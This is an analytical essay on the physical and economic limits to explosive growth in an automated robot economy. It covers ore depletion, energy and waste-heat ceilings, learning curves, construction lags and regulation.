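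Companies could postpone this slowdown by moving chips from other uses into robots and the data centres that control them, though they could do so only once. More efficient AI could also postpone it by letting each chip control more robots. If the computing needed per robot halved every year, the number of robots could double every year with no increase in chip output, for as long as the improvement lasted.

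Older chips could get round the problem for longer, but they would require more equipment and electricity. If they made computing ten times as expensive, the slowdown should be smaller than the 1.7-fold slowdown found when robots and computing both cost ten times as much. If they made it 100 times as expensive, growth might be too slow to count as an explosion. Whether older chips would be an adequate substitute therefore depends on how much computing a robot worker would need, which is unknown.

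## Drags that worsen with scale, and physical ceilings

Building more plants can relieve a shortage of gearboxes or chips, but not a shortage of rich ore. A growing robot economy would have to dig poorer ore, put solar panels on worse land and haul materials further. Each new machine would add slightly less output than the last, so growth would slow as the economy expanded. Eventually the economy would be using all the available supply of some input, perhaps sunlight.

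### From exponential growth to a power law

Suppose yearly output is a × K^p, where K is capital relative to its starting level. If p is 1, doubling capital doubles output. If p is 0.95, doubling capital raises output 1.93-fold, and if p is 0.7, only 1.62-fold. When the economy reinvests everything and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate

g = a × K^(p − 1)

For any p below 1, this rate falls as K rises. Solving for capital after t years gives

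K = [1 + (1 − p) × a × t]^(1/(1 − p))

Capital then grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. At p = 0.9, it eventually grows as the tenth power of time. The growth rate halves every 1/(1 − p) doublings of capital, which is every 20 doublings at p = 0.95 and about every three at p = 0.7. Each economy in the table starts at one doubling a year.

| p | Growth rate after ten doublings of capital | Years for ten doublings | Years for twenty doublings |
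|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 71% of its start | 12 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 14 | 43 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 22 | 108 |
| 0.7 | 12.5% | 34 | 303 |

As with constant factors, wear makes the slowdown worse. With a = 1 and wear of 10% a year, the growth rate starts at 0.9 a year. After ten doublings it is 0.61 at p = 0.95, but 0.025 at p = 0.7. Wear also turns this drag into a ceiling, because growth stops once capital reaches (a/d)^(1/(1 − p)) times its starting level, where d is the annual wear rate. The ceiling is much higher when p is close to 1. It is about 2,000 times the starting level at p = 0.7 and 10^20 times at p = 0.95.

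### The knife-edge objection

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay (November 2023) argues that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from assuming p = 1. If p is even slightly lower, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually fades. If it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and they usually distrust models that depend on one parameter having an exact value.

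Erdil and Besiroglu answer that a larger economy also produces more ideas. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarises their review, explains that innovation raises productivity throughout the economy, so output grows by a larger proportion than the machines and workers do. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the return to research, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. This means roughly that doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^0.32, or 1.25. If research grows along with capital, the effective exponent is p + 0.32, and growth accelerates for any p above 0.68.

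This moves the edge well away from p = 1, but it depends on the return to research holding up. The Foundation for American Innovation essay predicts that this return will fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, and objects that research findings are not the same as useful output. Epoch AI describes the theory as strong evidence that still leaves room for other bottlenecks.

A second answer, which needs no new technology, is that the knife edge is sharp only if growth continues forever. If an economy starts out doubling once a year, ten doublings take 12 years at p = 0.95, 10 years at p = 1 and 8.5 years at p = 1.05. In year 29, the economy with p = 1.05 becomes infinitely large in the model, while the one with p = 0.95 has grown a million-fold. But neither would get that far, because the world economy's energy use can double only about nine more times on earth, as the sunlight figures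 below show.

After nine doublings, growth is at 54% of its starting rate if p = 0.9 and 15% if p = 0.7. The first would act much like a constant-factor slowdown of less than two, while the second would leave growth too slow to call an explosion. The essay shows that p matters but doesn't estimate it for an automated economy, and its objection succeeds only if p is well below 1.

#### Returns in heavy industry

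In heavy industry, p should be close to 1, because a firm that builds a second steelworks identical to the first, and supplies it with the same ore, electricity and robots, should get the same output again. Returns fall only if something about the second plant is worse, such as its ore, its site or its distance from customers.

The Foundation for American Innovation's evidence of diminishing returns mostly comes from economies that cannot scale up all their inputs at once. Its essay mentions Qatar, where labour has outgrown other inputs: a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional worker worth very little. The essay also notes that economies usually recover quickly from temporary shocks, whereas in the simplest constant-returns models a shock would lower output permanently. But those economies had human workforces, and everyone agrees that p is well below 1 when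 the workforce is fixed.

The essay's warning about aggregation applies more directly. New York may become more productive as skilled people move in, but the places they leave lose out, and New York eventually becomes congested. Similarly, even if one firm can duplicate a steelworks cheaply, the whole world may not be able to duplicate all its steelworks cheaply.

Country data provide a weak check. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies its less detailed method to 18 rich countries and estimates a maximum growth rate of 0.54 a year for the United States, close to that of the typical country. At p = 0.9, an economy ten times larger would produce about 21% less per unit of capital. The United States shows no obvious penalty of this kind, although its economy is far larger than the others. However, all these countries buy ore and fuel on the same world markets, so comparing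 them cannot reveal a shortage that affects them all. The best evidence on such shortages comes from mining.

### Poorer ores

An ore's grade is the share of it that is metal. For the estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that the cost of mining a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the grade, because halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Smelting costs stay the same, since mines first turn the ore into a concentrate of standard quality.

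The rule is a compromise between two studies. One, covering 34 metals, found that energy use along the whole supply chain rises less than proportionally as ore grade falls, scaling with grade to the power −0.6. The other, limited to mining and milling, found a steeper relationship, because miners grind poor ore more finely to free the metal. In Chile, copper grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, while the mines' energy consumption rose 46%. The rule would explain the part of that increase that came from processing a third more rock per tonne of copper. The rest would have come from finer grinding, higher output or other causes.

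Almost all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the capital stock would therefore require mining roughly that much again. The next table gives Binder's estimates, with the first copper cost filled in from the rule.

| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest copper ore in use | Mining capital per tonne of copper | Per tonne of nickel | Per tonne of iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
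| Today | 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 | 1.5 | at most 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 | 2.5 | at most 1.4 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 | below 4, with seabed mining | at most 1.4 |

Using poorer ores makes little difference for iron, because even the worst ores in use contain about half as much metal as the best. It is a bigger problem for nickel, because the richest tenth of deposits holds only 1.7% of the world's nickel. Nodules on one part of the Pacific seabed hold twice as much nickel as all land reserves, but by 2025 nobody had mined them commercially, mainly because international regulators had not finished the rules.

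The copper estimate for a tenfold economy looks too low. At today's copper use per unit of capital, such an economy would require mining another 7,200 million tonnes. Binder cites estimates of 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes for all remaining copper, including undiscovered deposits. He acknowledges that the smooth extrapolation probably breaks down around this point.

#### The mineralogical barrier

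The geologist Brian Skinner proposed in 1976 that the cost of extracting copper, nickel, zinc and other scarce metals would eventually jump. These metals occur in two forms. In ores with more than about 0.1% metal, they form separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from the rock. Below that level, single metal atoms are locked inside the crystals of common rock, and a processor has to break down the whole rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy per tonne. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier because they are so abundant.

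Crossing it would not necessarily stop growth. In Binder's model, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.75 a year if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need 20 times as much capital. If the same pattern held, it would fall to about 0.6 with 100 times as much capital and about 0.2 with 1,000 times as much. The true effect would be larger, since these figures count the extra mining equipment but not the extra energy.

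The economy could avoid most of that cost by using aluminium. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones. Aluminium makes up 8% of the earth's crust, so copper would be a growing drag for a few doublings and then a small constant factor.

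Some rarer metals have worse substitutes. Strong magnets need dysprosium to work at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with more common rare earths, so getting enough of it might mean mining and processing 50 to 100 times its mass. Ferrite magnets don't need dysprosium, but they store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. One type of hydrogen plant requires iridium, and the world produces only seven or eight tonnes of it a year, though another type does without it.

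Binder expects poorer metal ores to take about 0.02 off the yearly growth rate over the first several doublings. If capital wears out at about 9% a year, this means output per unit of capital would fall roughly 2% while the economy grew five- to tenfold, which corresponds to a p of about 0.99. This estimate covers only metals, and nobody seems to have published a similar one for crowded sites, longer transport routes or water. Still, those drags would have to be about ten times as strong as metal depletion to bring p down to 0.9.

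### Oil and the electrified economy

Oil depletion would slow growth much more than metal depletion. Producers have already extracted about half of the 3,100 billion barrels that *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts as recoverable. Building the capital for an economy twice as large would take another 700 to 1,000 billion, leaving a sixth to a quarter of the original total. By then, producing a barrel would require about twice as much capital. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, far more than remain.

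Doubling the capital needed for oil and gas lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.73. Over a single doubling of the economy, that corresponds to a p of about 0.9, a far stronger drag than metals impose. This estimate slightly overstates the drag, because the price of natural gas would rise more slowly than that of oil. People have used only about 16% of the world's recoverable gas, so gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large. Coal could last even longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

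The drag would end when the economy switched to electricity. Binder models the switch by removing fossil fuels from every industry and assuming that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Electricity demand rises 1.42-fold. Growth is slower on the electrified grid, at 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and batteries, because the equipment costs more. But sunlight does not become scarcer after the first few doublings, so the growth rate would then stay roughly constant.

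Binder's figures also show when switching away from oil and gas would speed up growth. If oil and gas took five times as much capital as now, growth would be 0.58, still faster than on nuclear power. At ten times, it would be 0.41. Interpolation between these figures suggests that growth would be faster on nuclear power once oil and gas needed about seven times as much capital, and on solar power with storage at about nine times. Concern for the climate would be a reason to switch much sooner and accept slower growth. In his August essay, Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy nearer to two years than one, slightly longer than these rates imply.

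#### How fast power stations can copy themselves

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. If payback takes T years and all the power goes into making more panels, the power supply can grow at a rate of at most 1/T a year. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this limit to every industry. With present solar panels, the payback time for electricity is 1.57 years, counting the whole supply chain, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. Machine tools, the next most restrictive industry in the electrified case, would allow a rate of 12.6 a year.

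Under this part's assumptions, which let production methods change, the whole economy grows at 1.15 a year on fossil fuels and 0.48 on solar power. Electrification therefore slows growth by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 in the earlier calculation. The slowdown is larger when everything else is faster, because power then becomes the bottleneck.

Today's solar panels slow growth by a constant factor, and Binder asks how far better designs could shorten their payback time. Most of a panel's material helps it survive 25 years outdoors, but in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its replacements. He describes a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two light-absorbing layers each half a micrometre thick. Machines would unroll the film on the ground and staple it down with steel staples, and batteries made from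 iron ore would store power overnight.

With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, such a system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. The factories need energy too, and in a fast-growing economy they have little time to offset it. When those factories and the time needed to build them are included, the power system could double in 16 days at best. Binder's four designs range from 9 to 23 days.

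A doubling time of weeks seems plausible as a limit for the energy system, but it is weak evidence of how fast the whole economy could double. Binder's design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and researchers have tested one battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, though it would have to last a year. Binder also used an AI model to size much of the equipment. He thinks robots and chips might double more slowly than power, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from basic physics.

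### How much room is left on earth

Even a huge resource does not last long if demand doubles every year. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a 2026 conference paper, makes this point about fuels and finds that uncertainty over the remaining amounts does not affect its conclusions. If a resource would last R years at present use, and use grows at a rate g, it lasts

T = ln(1 + g × R) / g

Lithium reserves would last about 125 years at today's rate of mining, but only 6.5 years if demand doubled every year. Known lithium resources are nearly four times as large as reserves, yet counting all of them would add only two years. The timing of a ceiling therefore depends less on the size of a reserve than on whether anything can replace the resource.

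#### Thirty doublings or nine

The earth receives about 174 petawatts (PW) of sunlight (1 PW is a million billion watts). At about 100 watts each, Forethought's 10^14 humanoids would use 10 PW.

That limit leaves room for 30 doublings of the number of humanoids, but only nine doublings of humanity's total energy use, which is now about 0.018 PW. The 100,000 or so humanoids in Forethought's baseline would draw about 10 megawatts, nearly two million times less than the world economy uses. The humanoids would have to double 21 times to use as much power as the world does now, so only the last nine doublings would be of an economy that uses at least as much energy as today's.

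Nine doublings is the better figure for forecasting total physical output, since robots need mines, smelters and factories that also use power. Even for humanoids, 30 is generous. Binder assumes a working robot draws about a kilowatt, ten times as much as a human body, which would remove three doublings.

Land area sets a tighter limit. At a sunny site, Binder's thin panels would average 40 watts per square metre after allowing for night, dirt and heat. Supplying today's 0.018 PW would take about 450,000 square kilometres, the area of Sweden. Covering all the earth's land would yield 6 PW, so Forethought's 10 PW would require either panels at sea or much more efficient ones. Covering a tenth of the land would let energy use grow 33-fold, or five doublings.

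Some materials would run short before land did. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates in its fourth part that the panels would exhaust present reserves of iodine and caesium at around 0.1 PW, two or three doublings from now. Seawater contains much more iodine, and other panel designs may not need caesium. Tin becomes a problem nearer 1 PW. These figures cover one generation of panels, so an economy that replaced its panels every year would also have to recycle them almost completely.

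#### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Shulman expected limits on how fast the planet can shed that heat to be one of the things that would end growth, and a rough calculation supports this. The earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface and radiates the same amount back to space. Releasing another 8.7 PW of heat, equal to 5% of incoming sunlight, would add 17 watts per square metre. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, the surface would have to warm by about 5°C to restore the balance. Extra water vapour and melting ice would probably at least double that warming.

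If people accepted 1°C of direct warming, they could release about 1.7 PW of heat, 95 times today's energy use. Energy use could then double six or seven times, two or three fewer than the sunlight limit allows.

This calculation applies fully to nuclear power, fossil fuels and solar power beamed from space, which all add heat the earth would not otherwise have received. Panels on the ground partly avoid the problem because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. The benefit depends on how dark the surface beneath them is. Desert sand reflects about a third of sunlight and a dark panel about a tenth, so in a sunny desert each square metre of panel would add roughly 50 watts of heat while delivering 40 watts of electricity. Panels over sea or forest, which are already dark, would add very little heat.

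#### Moving the ceiling

Using less energy per unit of output would leave more room for growth, though perhaps not much in heavy industry. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and that ratio has hardly changed in decades. Reaching the minimum would let these plants about double their output once more with the same energy.

Replacing the scarce input altogether can achieve far more. *Explosive Growth from Substitution* argues that land limited the economy before 1750, when people relied on it for fuel as well as food. Later growth in population, wages and capital should have made land much scarcer and raised rents sharply, but rents stayed almost flat because coal, which takes up little land, replaced firewood and animal power. A ceiling calculated in 1750 from the area of woodland would have been too low because it left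 out coal.

A similar escape from the limits on sunlight and heat would probably require moving industry into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* extends the argument to other stars, where the speed of light limits expansion. If settlers spread outwards at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. They reach new resources only at the surface of this expanding sphere, which gives the power law above with p = 2/3, so even an economy expanding across the galaxy could not keep growing exponentially.

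### Little warning before a ceiling

The simplest model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate is

g = r × (1 − K/C)

Here C is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when the economy is far below it. The growth rate falls below r by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling already reached. The table shows an economy that would double every year without the ceiling.

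| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate relative to r | Years since 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.8 |

At 10% of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower, which statisticians could easily mistake for a mild recession or a measurement error. About three years later, the growth rate has halved.

Growth data also cannot reliably distinguish a nearby ceiling from an almost harmless drag. Suppose the growth rate falls by about a tenth over three doublings. This could happen in an economy with p = 0.95 or in one that has just reached 10% of a logistic ceiling. After three more doublings, the first would still be growing at 81% of its original rate and the second at 20%.

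Real ceilings may give even less warning than the logistic curve suggests. If each unit of output needs a fixed amount of some input and nothing can replace it, growth can continue at full speed until all of that input is in use. A long run of steady doublings would therefore be poor evidence that no ceiling was near. Physical measurements of sunlight, land and heat are more informative because they do not depend on past growth. Prices could also give warning. If land or power were about to become the limiting input, buyers would probably bid up its price before output slowed, just as rents should have soared after 1750 if land had still been the constraint.

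## Growth faster than exponential, and the frictions that remove it

If technology stays fixed, an automated economy grows at a constant rate until something runs short. Some forecasts instead predict that each doubling will take less time than the last. As production expands, manufacturers gain experience and researchers find better designs, so machines become cheaper to make. That raises output per unit of capital and speeds up growth. Frictions that would only slow steady doubling can remove this acceleration.

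### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how the cost of a product falls as manufacturers' total output to date rises. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The last column converts these estimates into the fall in cost at each doubling.

| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
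| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

Forethought used this range to guess that the growth rate would double after one to five doublings of the robot stock. The robot figure deserves little weight because it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide the raw data, and Forethought says it has no trustworthy figures for robots.

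The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied the return to research rather than to production experience. The 3 for the whole economy appears to be the inverse of their 0.32 return to research (1/0.32 is about 3.1). Applying it to robots assumes that research effort grows as fast as production. Even where costs have fallen as production grew, experience may not be the cause. If costs fell because of research elsewhere, and the pace of that research didn't depend on production, building robots faster would not make costs fall any sooner.

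Cheaper robots alone would do little for growth. Even if robots and computing were free, Binder's doubling time would fall only from 1.2 years to 1.1 at present rates of plant use. For the growth rate to double, steelworks, buildings, machine tools and power stations would also have to cost about half as much. Robot production starts from a tiny base and could double many times quickly, but these older industries would gain experience only about as fast as the economy grew. Forethought acknowledges that one type of capital with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest.

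### Adding up shrinking doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes T years and the doubling time halves after every n doublings. If the improvement is smooth, each doubling takes r = 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. Adding up all the doublings, however many there are, gives

T + T × r + T × r² + … = T / (1 − r)

The total is finite because each term is a fixed fraction of the previous one.

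| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Total time if the first doubling takes a year | Total after a fivefold slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 4.8 years | 24 years |
| 5 | 7.7 years | 39 years |

In the middle row, the first ten doublings take about 4.4 years and the next ten take only five months. A fivefold slowdown stretches these periods to 22 years and 26 months, but growth still accelerates in the same way. (The earlier example of a growth rate that doubles after every three doublings had the rate jump in steps, which gives a total of six years instead of 4.8.)

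The same growth can be written as an equation. If the growth rate is proportional to K^(1/n), where K is capital, then

dK/dt = c × K^p, with p = 1 + 1/n

where c is a constant. Ichida (2026), in *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, gives the standard result that the solution reaches infinity at a finite date whenever p is above 1. Mathematicians call this blow-up.

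Nobody expects output to become infinite. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* calls the equivalent result in models of AI progress implausible, because improvements eventually reach physical limits and may slow long before that. The useful question is how much growth would accelerate before it slowed.

### What a fixed wait does

A constant-factor slowdown postpones the date of blow-up, but a fixed wait between making capital and using it can abolish that date altogether. Suppose all growth today depends on the capital that existed L years ago:

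dK/dt = c × K(t − L)^p

During the first L years, growth depends only on capital from before the start, which is known and finite, so capital grows by a finite amount over that period. Capital in those years then determines growth over the next L years, which must also be finite, and so on. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) calls this the method of steps and notes that it is especially simple when growth depends only on the lagged value, in which case a solution exists for all time.

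For example, take p = 2, so the doubling time halves after every doubling. With c = 1 and one unit of capital at the start, the economy without a lag reaches infinity after exactly one year. With a one-year lag, and capital constant at one unit before the start, the economy has 2 units after one year, 4.3 after two, 13 after three and about 78 after four. It still grows faster than exponentially, but output remains finite at every date.

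A friction that only slows exponential growth can therefore be a qualitative limit on accelerating growth. The next table shows how its effect builds up. Without friction, the economy starts with a doubling time of 12 months, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The last column is approximate because it applies the equation for steady growth with a lag at each level of technology.

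| Doublings completed | Doubling time without friction | With a fivefold slowdown | With a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 5 years | 16 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 9 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 15 months | 6 months |
| 9 | 6 weeks | 7.5 months | 4 months |
| 30 | 9 hours | 2 days | 4 weeks |

The lag is by far the milder friction at the start, but after 30 doublings it is much more severe than the other, because each round of building still takes six months however good the machines are. However, the world's energy use can double only about nine times on earth, and over that range the lag leaves much of the acceleration in place. Nine doublings take about four years without friction, about six with the lag, and nearly 12 with the lag if technology never improves.

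The proof requires a minimum lag, and a long average lag is not enough. Ichida studied an equation in which growth depends on a weighted average of past values, with the most recent counting most. This is like an economy in which some capital takes years to enter service and some takes almost no time. Blow-up still happens, however long the average lag. His formulas imply that if an economy's growth rate would double with every three doublings of the economy without lags, it would eventually take seven with them, so the lags weaken the acceleration without removing it. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) adds a lower limit on the date of blow-up, which implies that lags of this kind cannot make blow-up happen sooner in an economy that has been growing.

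Factories have a minimum construction time, but better software could improve every existing machine at once. Growth would then depend partly on present technology, and the simple proof would no longer apply. A similar argument still rules out blow-up if capital must at least double each time the growth rate doubles, as in Forethought's range. That argument fails if technology improves as quickly as in the table's row for computer chips.

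The construction lag might also shrink. If robots halved construction times whenever they halved the doubling time, the lag would slow growth by a constant factor and acceleration would continue. The lag changes the kind of growth, rather than just its speed, only when some step has a minimum duration that engineers can neither shorten nor avoid.

### Faster methods that already exist

Growth could also speed up without new technology, because firms chose today's production methods when workers were expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast an automated economy could grow if firms chose again, using only current or past methods.

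Binder considers four changes. The first removes offices, payroll services, drivers' cabs and other things that factories need only because people work there. The second brings average plants closer to the best ones. The third uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner. At one doubling a year, the economy would grow more than a billion-fold during the life of a 30-year machine, so for most of its working life the machine would be a tiny part of the economy. The fourth uses more labour and less other equipment, since robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage.

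He also finds that the maximum growth rate implied by American production methods fell by more than half between 1947 and 2017. Firms had replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed for each unit of output. In his example, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers would be a better choice for a robot economy than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

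| Production methods, with construction lags and round-the-clock staffing | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without the needs of human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| Best methods from 1947 to 2017, for the most comparable goods, without the needs of human workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
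| Best methods from 1947 to 2017, for all comparable goods, with the first three changes | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The faster end is less secure because he could compare only 97 of the 398 industries with their past versions, and his limits on how much cheaper machines could become are an AI model's estimates, unsupported by measurements. He is most confident about removing the needs of human workers, which by itself shortens each doubling by about three months.

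Construction lags slow these faster economies more. With a six-month lag, the one-line lag equation implies that machines that are 1% more productive raise the growth rate by about 0.75% when that rate is 0.68 per year, but by only 0.54% when it is 1.7. The better methods are also a one-time gain. Once every industry had adopted them, growth would settle at a higher constant rate, and Binder concludes that existing and historical methods could not raise it much further.

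### What animals show about machines

Forethought bases its upper limit on speed, doublings in days or weeks, on fruit flies and rats. Bacteria can double much faster. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the shortest time in which a bacterial cell can copy itself at about 500 seconds, or eight minutes. Forethought excludes bacteria because they may be too simple to build complex machines, and uses animals with brains instead.

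Small objects can grow faster because they have more surface for their volume and can take in material more quickly. The same may be true of machinery. One engineer, commenting on Binder's series, estimated that a machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, though ovens and electric motors would not speed up in the same way.

Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, are biology's version of a machine tool because they have to produce more ribosomes. APS Physics describes a model by Kostinski and Reuveni that links the speed limit on bacterial growth to this requirement. A factory system faces a similar limit if its slowest essential machine takes a long time to make another like itself.

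Fruit flies show that a self-copying system with a brain can double in days, but not that a system able to make steel, chips and power stations could. Flies and rats also eat food that other organisms have already made, so their doubling times leave out much of the supply chain. Algae avoid that problem by living on sunlight, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or form large, stable structures. Forethought suggests that fast-copying machines could stop reproducing and start building more complex machines, either by a built-in rule or on instructions from AI. That is possible in principle, but nobody has designed such a system.

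Animal doubling times don't limit how fast machines could double, either. A commenter on Forethought's post objected that evolution has no reason to find the fastest possible design, just as a cheetah's top speed is not a limit for robots. On that view, animals show what is possible, and better-designed machines could beat them. The logic is correct, but the objection gives no evidence that machines could even match animals.

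Forethought also extrapolates learning curves until robots reach the earth's carrying capacity, after about 30 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, the last takes a few days if the growth rate doubles every five doublings, a few hours if it doubles every three, and less than a second if it doubles every time.

That calculation applies 30 doublings of experience to the whole economy, although most of the economy's capital is not robots and energy use can double only about nine times. With nine doublings, the same learning rates give final doubling times of about 3.5 months, six weeks and 17 hours. A six-month lag would lengthen the middle estimate to about four months. Doubling in weeks would therefore require fast learning throughout heavy industry and much shorter construction times.

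### When ideas get harder to find

Learning and research may also give smaller returns as technology advances. With Bloom and colleagues' return to research of 0.32, doubling the level of technology takes about 3.1 doublings of research effort, or almost nine times as much, and the next doubling takes almost nine times as much again. A human research workforce cannot grow like that for long.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from spring 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether AI would change this. Clancy gives an example in which innovation requires many tasks, and each takes 1% more hours every year. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the freed workers supply exactly the extra hours, and growth stays at 2%. He thinks this fits the last century, when automation kept advancing without speeding up growth. In his example, growth explodes only if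 automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task. He sees a 10–20% chance that growth will be ten times its past rate for at least a decade.

Tamay Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%. He replies that earlier machines automated small parts of production and often required expensive changes elsewhere, while AI could take over many tasks at once. He also argues, as he did with Erdil, that a larger automated economy would produce more ideas.

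There is little disagreement about the narrower case of full automation. Clancy accepts that if machines can do everything, growth feeds back into discovery. Acceleration would then be weaker if ideas became harder to find, but it would not disappear. In a simple model where research effort grows in step with capital and has a return of 0.32, the growth rate eventually doubles about every four doublings of capital. This is still within Forethought's range. It is about one more than the 3.1 doublings of research effort implied by that return, because capital keeps growing while research catches up.

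However, more AI researchers would not shorten every experiment. Testing whether a new alloy or battery lasts a year takes a year, no matter how many AI systems work on it. They could test many designs at once or find ways to predict wear from shorter trials, but if each new design depended on the results of the last, testing would add a fixed lag to research, on top of the lag in construction.

Growth would stop accelerating if the return to research fell to zero or technology reached its physical limits. That would rule out forecasts in which doubling times keep shrinking, but it would not change Binder's yearly doubling, which assumes fixed technology. Binder expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, once AI minds vastly outnumber human ones.

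## Regulation, demand and the choice to keep growing

Poor ores and slow construction would hold back a robot economy even if everyone wanted it to grow. People could also choose to limit its growth, by regulating it or by not buying what it makes. Engineering estimates cannot show how much people would limit it, because these estimates cover what machines could produce, not what people would allow or buy.

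### Permits, taxes and quotas

Permits take time to get. According to Canada's Johnson Shoyama Graduate School of Public Policy, developers usually have to submit technical documents, environmental reports and safety plans, and large projects may also need public consultation and approval from several levels of government. If inspectors keep every finished plant idle while they review it, the wait adds to the lag each time a plant is built. By the one-line lag equation, an economy that makes 0.8 units of output a year per unit of capital and needs six months to build a plant doubles every 1.2 years. A two-year inspection of each plant would lengthen the doubling time to 2 years, and a ten-year inspection would lengthen it to about 4.4 years.

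A wait before construction can do less damage, because no machines stand idle. Firms could apply now for the plants that a larger economy will need in two years, so that only the first plants come late. But if a fixed staff of officials can approve only 100 plants a year, permits limit growth as a fixed supply of imported parts would, and growth stops once every permit goes to replacing a worn-out plant. The same permit rules could therefore cause a short delay or a ceiling, depending on whether the permit office grows with the economy.

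Moorhouse, summarizing his interview with Binder, claims that the economy would double roughly every year even under "heavy regulation". In Binder's tenfold-cost case, the economy still doubles in about two years, which gives the claim some support when regulation makes robots expensive. That case does not cover long waits for permits, which *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* assumes will not occur.

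Safety rules mostly require extra resources. If every plant needs a fifth more equipment to meet a safety standard, output per unit of capital falls by a sixth whatever the size of the economy, so the rule slows growth by a constant factor. A tax uses up no equipment by itself. It slows growth if the government spends the revenue on consumption, but not if it spends the money on new power stations.

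Local politics can raise costs too. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) tests whether local opposition makes construction more expensive where regional governments have more power, and finds that decentralisation raises the construction cost of coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants in democracies. This would increasingly slow a robot economy's growth if developers used up the sites with the least local opposition first.

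If governments set a fixed quota on electricity use at twice today's level, physical output could roughly double, with any further growth coming from efficiency gains. A quota that rose by 5% a year would hold long-run growth to about 5% a year, just as a slowly growing supply of imported parts would. Governments that wanted to slow growth for safety could choose such a rate.

### Who would buy the output?

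The Foundation for American Innovation argues that production needs consumers as well as machines. In an ordinary economy, production generates incomes, which people spend on what the economy produces. If the owners of capital spent everything they earned on more capital, production would soon outrun consumption. Profits would collapse, leaving investors with the industrial equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities".

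Consumers could not absorb the output forever, because a day has only 24 hours and the senses can take in only so much. The essay's example is the comedian Jay Leno, who owns far more cars than he can use, so his collection is closer to savings than to consumption. As people grow richer, they also compete more for status, and extra factories cannot raise everyone's rank.

The essay concedes that a shortfall in spending is usually temporary, since central banks and governments can restore demand. Such a slump would cause a one-off delay in growth. But if the people able to pay wanted nothing more, nobody would build new factories, and growth would reach a ceiling.

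That ceiling may be well above today's output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. But tenfold growth takes only about 3.3 doublings. In his example of an economy that reinvests half its output, production and consumption both double every 20 months, so after the slow initial build-up they would grow tenfold in about five and a half years.

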